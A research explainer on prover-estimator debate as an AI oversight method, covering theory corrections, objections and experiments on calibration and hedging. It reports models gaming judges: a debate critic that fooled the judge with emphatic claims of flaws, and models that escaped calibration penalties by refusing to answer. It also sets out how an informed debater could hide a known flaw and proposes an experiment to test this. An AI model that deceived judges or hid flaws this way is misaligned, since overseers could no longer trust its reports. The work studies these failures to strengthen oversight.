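If the estimator says 50%, e₂ is 0.5 and the prover gains at least 0.031. The prover also has an even chance of the reward in step 1, which adds 0.008 on average, for a total of at least 0.039. An estimator that truthfully said 100% throughout would lose only the full step 1 reward of 1/64, or 0.016. The estimator therefore loses at least 0.023 more by saying 50%.

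The estimator can choose when to take a loss, but it can't avoid one. To keep its probabilities consistent, it might say 50% for the claim, then be off by 12.5 percentage points on the subclaims and by 3.1 points on the subclaims below those. The judge then rules that the last subclaim is true, and the estimator loses 0.031 on the ruling.

This penalty is less than a tenth of the Brier score's penalty for saying 50% about a claim that is certainly true, which is 0.25. But the Brier score requires somebody to know whether the original claim is true, whereas here the judge only has to rule on one small claim at the end.

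### The price of a delicate argument

With d splits, an honest prover can guarantee itself 1/ρ^(d+1), so delicate arguments earn far less.

| | Majority of 90 studies, 60 in favour | Ten steps, all necessary |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 4 | 10 |
| Guaranteed reward with two splits | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| Guaranteed reward with five splits | 1/4,096 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Cost of saying 50%, two splits | 0.023 | 0.0045 |

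Smaller rewards make training slower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a reward gap of 1/n takes on the order of n debates to give a useful training signal. The estimator also needs more precise probabilities, so that its remaining errors are small compared with the reward. The size of its strategy grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing that error from 1/64 to 1/1,000 makes the strategy about 244 times larger for the same number of subclaims.

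If a designer keeps the factor at 4, correct but delicate arguments will lose. Suppose a true claim rests on ten necessary steps, each of which rests on ten more, and all of them are true. The estimator assigns the claim 0%. It then treats exactly one of the ten steps as false, with each equally likely to be that one. Every step gets 90%, and the argument is certain to fail, which agrees with the 0%. When the prover picks a step and splits it, the estimator divides that step's 10% chance of being false equally among the ten smaller steps and gives each of them 99%, so its estimates remain consistent.

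The judge rules the last step true, and the prover gains 0.01. If the estimator had truthfully said 100% from the start, it would have lost 0.016. It did better by denying a true claim, using doubts too small for anyone to punish.

Raising the factor to 10 fixes this, because the estimator then loses only 0.001 by telling the truth and still loses 0.01 by denying the claim. But the elaborate rules don't help with a chain. Its ρ is the number of steps at each split, so the rewards shrink at least as fast as the number of steps at the bottom grows. A judge could do as well by checking some of the hundred bottom steps at random.

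The same example shows why the protocol can't simply accept such arguments. If one of the hundred bottom steps were false and nobody could find it, the estimator would give the same numbers, and they would be right. The only difference would be the prover's average gain, which is 0.01 for the sound argument and zero for the flawed one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust delicate arguments when the steps depend on fuzzy human judgements. They point out that scientists who combine many studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. In their example of an AI system defending a large software change, the prover can offer many tests of the code. The estimator may not find any single test convincing, but together the tests can make it likely that the code works. This is a good defence for questions where evidence accumulates, but it is less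 persuasive for mathematics, where a proof normally needs every step.

### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who were not among the original authors, found and corrected the error. The problem was the definition of stability, which limited the estimator's errors in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. The corrected definition limits errors in the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

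The difference matters when errors occur together. In the example with 90 studies, suppose the estimator assigns a 20% chance that some group of 15 of the 60 supporting studies is wrong. Each supporting study still has a 95% chance of being right, but once one turns out to be wrong, the probability for each of the others drops to about 76%. The old definition would have counted this as a large error, so an argument didn't have to survive it. If the estimator had to stay within five points of the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers, the chance of 15 failures would be at most about one in five million.

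An estimator looking for an easy way to cast doubt will choose errors that occur together, as in the chain of ten steps. A definition that leaves out such errors makes arguments look much more stable than they are. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language post about the first version, described a stable argument as one where 90% for each subclaim might support 95% for the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, 90% for each of the 60 supporting studies could leave the conclusion as low as 60%.

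The first version also obtained stability by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, and warned that nobody can confirm independence just by questioning the judge. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by a self-described outsider to debate research, formalizes this weakness. Under the corrected definition, a majority vote relies less on independence, because a ρ of 4 already allows for the estimator's doubts all falling together. But the prover still has to find enough separate evidence to vote on, and a vote among 90 studies is unrealistic for the estimator in the proof because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims.

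### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem for methods that break arguments down. Barnes also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and expected a new one, but the revised version kept the original title.

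Barnes objected that the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunctive argument, where every step has to be correct. The objection was to the old definition, which required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. The corrected definition allows such arguments but gives them a high ρ. In practice this changes little, because a long chain still earns a tiny reward and does no better than random checking.

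Barnes also thought the protocol leaves the original examples unsolved. In those examples, Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one whose flaw neither debater can find. Prover-estimator debate stops the dishonest argument from winning, but it can also stop the honest one. Barnes said the difficulty was always completeness, the guarantee that honest arguments can win, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

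Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why Barnes saw so little reason to update. Pfau suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that these arguments need cause trouble only for completeness. If so, the result should be significant news to them. Pfau and Barnes can both be right. The protocol shows that a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw from itself as well as from its opponent, which nobody had shown for debates of this kind. But it doesn't show how often an honest prover will have a stable argument.

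Irving agreed with Barnes that this needs experiments, and thought that most studies since 2020 had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The people in the 2020 debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is that somebody might design a protocol that recognises when debaters would have noticed a flaw. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in a proof is sound, but they have no similar intuition about whether a huge number has a factor in some range.

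To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau suggested using questions such as whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different valid proof. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

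#### What the estimator has to know

The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In a single round, an estimator that says 90% then loses 0.9, as the table of ten subclaims shows. Irving replied that the theory gives both sides the same set of heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. Irving thought that if the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning or context, the prover shouldn't be able to hide things from it. This argument would fail if the prover were stronger than the estimator or a very different model.

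The requirement suits the goal of preventing hedging, since two copies of a model should be able to catch each other's evasions. But it also means the probabilities can only be as good as the model's ability to notice errors. If neither copy would notice a certain kind of flaw, 90% remains a safe answer.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised the case of a judge with a consistent bias, such as rating every positive-sounding claim as probable. Suppose the judge accepts all ten steps of a flawed argument because they sound positive. An estimator that gives each step 90% loses 0.1 on the ruling, whichever step the prover picks. If it predicts the bias and gives each step 100%, it implies that the false conclusion is certain, so it has to endorse the conclusion or contradict itself. An honest estimator then loses points because of the judge's mistake. Irving called this a big issue that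 would also affect a judge who could check every branch of an argument without debate.

### The same arguments without probabilities

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen and Chen, found a way to judge the same class of arguments without asking anyone for a probability. In their protocol, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. The opponent first works out ρ, which measures how easily a few wrong labels could overturn the conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with chances calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there. At the last subclaim, the prover wins if the judge agrees with its label.

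The opponent can catch a false claim by picking at random, without knowing or estimating where the flaw is. If the prover says that 60 of 90 studies support a conclusion, but most of the 90 don't, at least 15 of its 60 "true" labels must be wrong. A random pick among the 60 therefore finds a wrong label at least a quarter of the time. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ per split. With two splits and a ρ of 4, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 16, and 47 debates catch it with 95% probability. With a ρ of 10, the same confidence takes 299 debates.

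This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not only on average. An honest prover with a suitable argument wins every time, whatever its opponent does, and an honest opponent can use the same random procedure against any prover. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, so neither has to adapt to the other. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

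It also prevents hedging, because the prover can't answer "50%" and the opponent doesn't give answers at all. However, this means the prover can't express honest uncertainty either. An honest prover has to know the correct label for every subclaim, and the labels don't show how likely a doubtful step is to hold. Prover-estimator debate also needs a prover that knows its answers, but its estimator can at least report how much doubt remains.

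Delicate arguments require just as many questions to the judge here, and Li, Xun and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their checker sees the whole argument and has an honest opponent's help, but it can find out whether the bottom claims are true only by asking the judge. For an argument with d splits, each with sensitivity ρ, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^d. In the example with ten steps that each rest on ten more, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs the judge to rule on at least 90 of the hundred bottom steps.

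The proof treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. Li, Xun and colleagues doubt that anyone could examine the inner workings of human judgement as computer scientists examine those of a program to get around similar limits. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

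## What have experiments with language models shown?

Guan and Hou came closest to testing whether scored debaters hedge. They trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate. In the one debate they print, the estimator answers close to 50% at every level, but their other results suggest a simpler explanation than evasion.

### A prover and an estimator that didn't learn

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator were copies of the same small, open Llama model from Meta. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the subclaims.

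Guan and Hou trained the estimator and the prover for up to 100 rounds. After every round, they adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier penalty. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing badly estimated subclaims and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much when both were 1-billion-parameter models. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score swung widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The KL divergence between the trained prover and the original stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed the prover's behaviour. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar problems.

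The printed debate comes from the 3-billion-parameter model. Although the estimator could read the whole passage, it gave every subclaim a probability near 50%. The subclaims were poor. The first didn't represent the claim it was meant to support, and the second had no direct connection to the first.

Inability is a better explanation than strategy for the estimator's answers near 50%. Guan and Hou write in their abstract of agents that "collapse into non-informative equilibria", which suggests that the models settled on a safe strategy, but the estimator's only reward was the Brier score, so it had nothing to gain by saying 50% when it believed 80%. (In the published protocol the estimator loses whatever the prover wins, but that rule didn't apply to Guan and Hou's estimator.) An estimator that is right 60% of the time should also answer near the middle. If it is calibrated and equally sure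 of every answer, it should say 60% or 40%, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. This is only a rough guide, since the accuracy figure and the printed debate come from different models.

The estimator learned to hedge only if its answers also moved towards 50% during training. Guan and Hou don't report its answers for the same subclaims before training, and one debate can't show how common such answers were. They also didn't plant any hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test how an estimator responds to an obfuscated argument. They don't think their results refute prover-estimator debate.

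In one comparison run that involved no training, a few rounds appeared to have a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. If a designer trained on such scores, a debater could learn to avoid penalties by giving unreadable answers. Turtel and colleagues prevented this in their forecasting experiment by penalizing every invalid answer at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast.

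### Do proper scores teach models to give one answer to everything?

Other researchers have trained models on proper scores outside debate, with better results. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used a 7-billion-parameter model and questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. They rewarded one version of the model for correct answers alone and another for correct answers plus a good Brier score.

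The table includes the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always states the same confidence gets 0.5.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

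The second model's AUROC rose well above 0.5, so it wasn't giving every answer the same confidence. But most of the improvement in its Brier score didn't depend on separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always gave 62% confidence would have had a calibration error of about zero and a Brier score of 0.235. Constant confidence would therefore have achieved about 0.135 of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21. Only the remaining 0.025 required distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is what a debate judge needs the confidence levels to do.

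That ability carried over well to other kinds of questions. Across six other question sets, the AUROC averaged 0.68, while the calibration error rose to 0.21. This is more useful to a judge than good calibration with a low AUROC, because a judge with a record of past answers can correct poor calibration but can't add distinctions that the probabilities don't make.

#### Bunching without a strategy

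Other models do tend to repeat a few numbers, usually high ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave confidences below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. They then trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with the combined reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Its calibration error fell, but it still used only a few numbers, and its AUROC didn't rise during training. On separate mathematics tests, the trained model did have a higher AUROC than the original, 0.82 against 0.72, but its confidence adjusted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

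Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from the answers it tries. If it says 95% almost every time, it rarely finds out what 60% would have earned. They prove that the training signal shrinks as the model gives other numbers less often. A debater could therefore give the same uninformative answer to everything without having learned that doing so is safe.

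They address this by teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response was correct, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then pick equal numbers of examples for each target. On the mathematics tests, this preparation raised the AUROC after reinforcement learning from 0.82 to 0.86 and cut the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086. It also helped with four other training methods.

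Narrow training data can cause the same problem. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence (2026)*, a filter left 1,107 training examples, most with a target confidence of 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. When the training set contained 729 examples with a target of 5% and 963 with a target of 95%, the model learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though it mostly chose one extreme or the other.

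#### Changing the claim instead of the number

Models have learned to evade calibration penalties, but in the recorded cases they did so by stating confidence near zero, not near one half. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* describes models trained on a single reward that combined correctness with a log score. These models often avoided the calibration penalty by refusing to answer and stating extremely low confidence. The same log score gave good results when the confidence statement was trained on a separate reward.

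Tan and colleagues worked out when a model gains from this evasion. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model also receives the log score for its confidence, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. On the questions with missing source material, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward correctly answered 20.2% of the easiest questions and 2.0% of the hardest, far fewer than the same model did when trained with a doubled Brier penalty. A debater that writes its own subclaims can use the same evasion, but an estimator that must rate somebody else's claims can't.

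Turtel and colleagues' forecasters were in the estimator's position, because they couldn't choose their questions. Since 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", a forecaster that always gave 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model scored 0.186 and the Brier-trained one 0.165, so training more than doubled the improvement over the constant forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039. The AUROC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, which suggests that much of the gain came from better calibration. Most of the events didn't happen, and the trained models appropriately gave more low probabilities instead of drifting towards 50%.

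### Do models withhold what they know?

If a model's stated confidence is uninformative, researchers can look for better information inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence (2026)* used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning is correct. The model's stated confidences were too high and had low resolution. The probe had better resolution and almost no calibration error.

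The models weren't necessarily hiding anything. A probe learns from labelled examples which internal patterns go with mistakes, and a model asked for its confidence may never have learned to use those patterns. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a simple probe on the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.55, while the model trained to state its confidence reached 0.69. The models and probes differ too much for a direct comparison, but training can evidently bring out information that a probe misses.

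Models also don't seem to shade their stated confidence just because they are told about a penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that average stated confidence hardly moved on three sets of questions. The models' decisions also earned less than they would have if the models had acted on their own confidence. People in experiments by Danz and colleagues did shade their reports once they saw exactly how each one would affect their chance of a prize. The model results are some evidence against spontaneous hedging, but they don't settle what a model would learn from thousands of rewards.

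### Confidence in debates

Debate seems to make models more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, every model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their final chance of winning at 75% or higher.

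The rise persisted when each model debated a copy of itself.

| Debate against a copy | First bet | Last bet |
|---|---|---|
| Private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Private bets, told that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Bets shown to the opponent | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Showing the bets to the opponent made almost no difference, so the models don't seem to have been bluffing. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception to the general overconfidence. When it debated itself, its opening bets averaged 43%, or 35% when the bets were public.

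In these debates, 50% would have been an honest and useful answer. If two evenly matched debaters each say they have a 75% chance of winning, the winner gets a Brier penalty of 0.0625 and the loser gets 0.5625, for an average of 0.3125. If they both say 50%, they average 0.25. Discouraging such answers would worsen the debaters' existing overconfidence.

However, the models bet on whether they would win the debate, and a debater can be overconfident about winning while hedging on a particular subclaim. Prasad and Nguyen also didn't train the models on their bets, and the models are now old. Their results show a starting tendency, but not how a calibration reward would change it.

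#### Debate training in 2026

Recent work on debate training provides little evidence about hedging because the debaters don't state probabilities. In the mathematics experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, the reward was the judge's decision. The critic learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that the other debater's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The team had to limit the length of the critic's visible arguments because, in early runs without a limit, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed.

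One would expect a debater rewarded for winning to exaggerate like this. The team could tolerate some exaggeration from Bob because his role is to put pressure on the first answer given by the other debater, Alice, and that answer is all they keep after training. If a system gave Bob's probabilities to users, Bob would need to be honest too.

The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many arguments and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. The only probability in its setup was the judge's estimate that the proposed solution was correct. On coding problems, when the group selected solutions for the judge's approval, they won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the critic's strongest arguments made no clear further difference. The group did not test debates that split a problem into subclaims, leaving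 them for later work.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with a solution, but not report how confident it was. They didn't train the models. With one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approve the critic's view, despite instructions to check for themselves. A confident but wrong critic would badly mislead such a judge, and a critic that always gave 50% would be of little help to it.

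None of these studies recorded a retreat to the middle, but they didn't give the debaters a scale on which to retreat.

### Do model forecasters shade towards 50%?

Forecasting studies offer more evidence, though much of it concerns weaker models than those now available. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2023 study found that GPT-4 did worse than human experts, and by 2024 a group of twelve models matched a crowd of 925 people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters (2025)* reported a Brier score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 and a median score of 0.0225 for experts hired by the forecasting website Metaculus. The experts' mean score was 0.1573, since a few confident mistakes can raise a mean a great deal, so the gap between o3's score and their median is misleading.

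Forecasting systems have improved rapidly since these early tests. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on language models as now competitive with expert human forecasters.

In 2025 there was good evidence that some model forecasts were too cautious. *AIA Forecaster (2025)* tested two ways of pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and both improved the Brier score. The better one was Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones.

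Its best result came from correcting the average of several forecasts, and an average can be too cautious even when no single forecast is. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises its estimate to 80%. Each piece multiplies the odds by four, so both together give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the two forecasts is only 80%. Moving the average towards 94% would improve it, even though neither forecaster hedged.

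A newer test gave the opposite result. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions, the Brier score got 1.68% worse. The two studies used different forecasting systems and questions, so comparing them can't establish whether newer models have stopped hedging. Still, a designer shouldn't assume a fixed amount of hedging and correct for it.

Correcting a model's probabilities using its past results can work well when its errors are consistent. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty (2026)*, Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and cut its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. Its AUROC stayed at 0.723 because the correction changed the probabilities but not their order. Human forecasters had an AUROC of 0.958 in the same comparison, a gap that recalibration could not have closed.

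Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement by using the forecaster's reasoning. For each question, they generated related questions whose answers constrain one another, and trained a second model to revise the forecasts together. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the second model couldn't see the reasoning behind the original forecasts. A debate judge who receives only probabilities may therefore miss much of what the debater has worked out.

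Asking related questions can also expose a debater that says 50% to everything. If the judge asks only about a claim and its opposite, the debater looks consistent because its two probabilities add up to 100%. But if the judge asks about four possible answers, exactly one of which is right, its probabilities add up to 200%. A debater could still pass this test without saying anything useful by giving each answer 25%.

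### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have compared debaters that know where a flaw is with debaters that don't, while varying how their probabilities are scored. The models and questions needed for this experiment already exist.

A researcher could take ten-step arguments in arithmetic or logic and make one step in each false, choosing errors that the debater rarely finds unaided. The researcher would privately tell one copy of the debater model which step is false, and would not tell another copy. Both copies would give the judge a probability that each step is true. The judge would know that each argument has one false step, and would record its own probabilities before and after reading the debater's answers.

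The informed copy also needs a reason to hide the flaw, so the researcher could give it a bonus whenever the judge picks the wrong step as the false one. If the judge picks the step with the lowest rating, the copy can deceive it with the smallest loss of score by rating the false step and one sound step at about 50%, with the sound one slightly lower, and the other eight at 100%. The table shows the average score per step before the bonus, and how much the judge's Brier score improves if the judge started at 90% for every step. The calculation groups nearby answers together so that the debater can't gain from tiny differences between them.

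| | Reveals the false step | 50% for two steps | 90% for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (negative) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Resolution counted double | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Judge's improvement | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |

Under the calibration score, any bonus should make the informed copy hide the flaw. Under the Brier score, hiding should begin to pay when the bonus exceeds 0.05, or 0.10 if resolution counts double. The researcher could raise the bonus gradually to see whether trained models start hiding the flaw near these points. They might not, given that Turtel and colleagues got noticeably different forecasters from five scores that all reward honesty. The researcher should also repeat each training run several times, because one run isn't enough to distinguish a score's effect from chance.

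The difficulties Guan and Hou had suggest starting with claims that a program can check, then training the estimator until its calibration improves on new subclaims, and only then letting the two models adapt to each other. Recording the debaters' answers before training would also be important, so that any movement towards the middle can be seen.

To tell hedging from inability, the researcher could question the informed copy again outside the debate, when no bonus is offered. The copy is hedging if it names the false step there but has learned to rate two steps at 50% in front of the judge. If it can no longer name the step, it has failed to keep or use the information, and a stronger penalty for hedging would be the wrong remedy.
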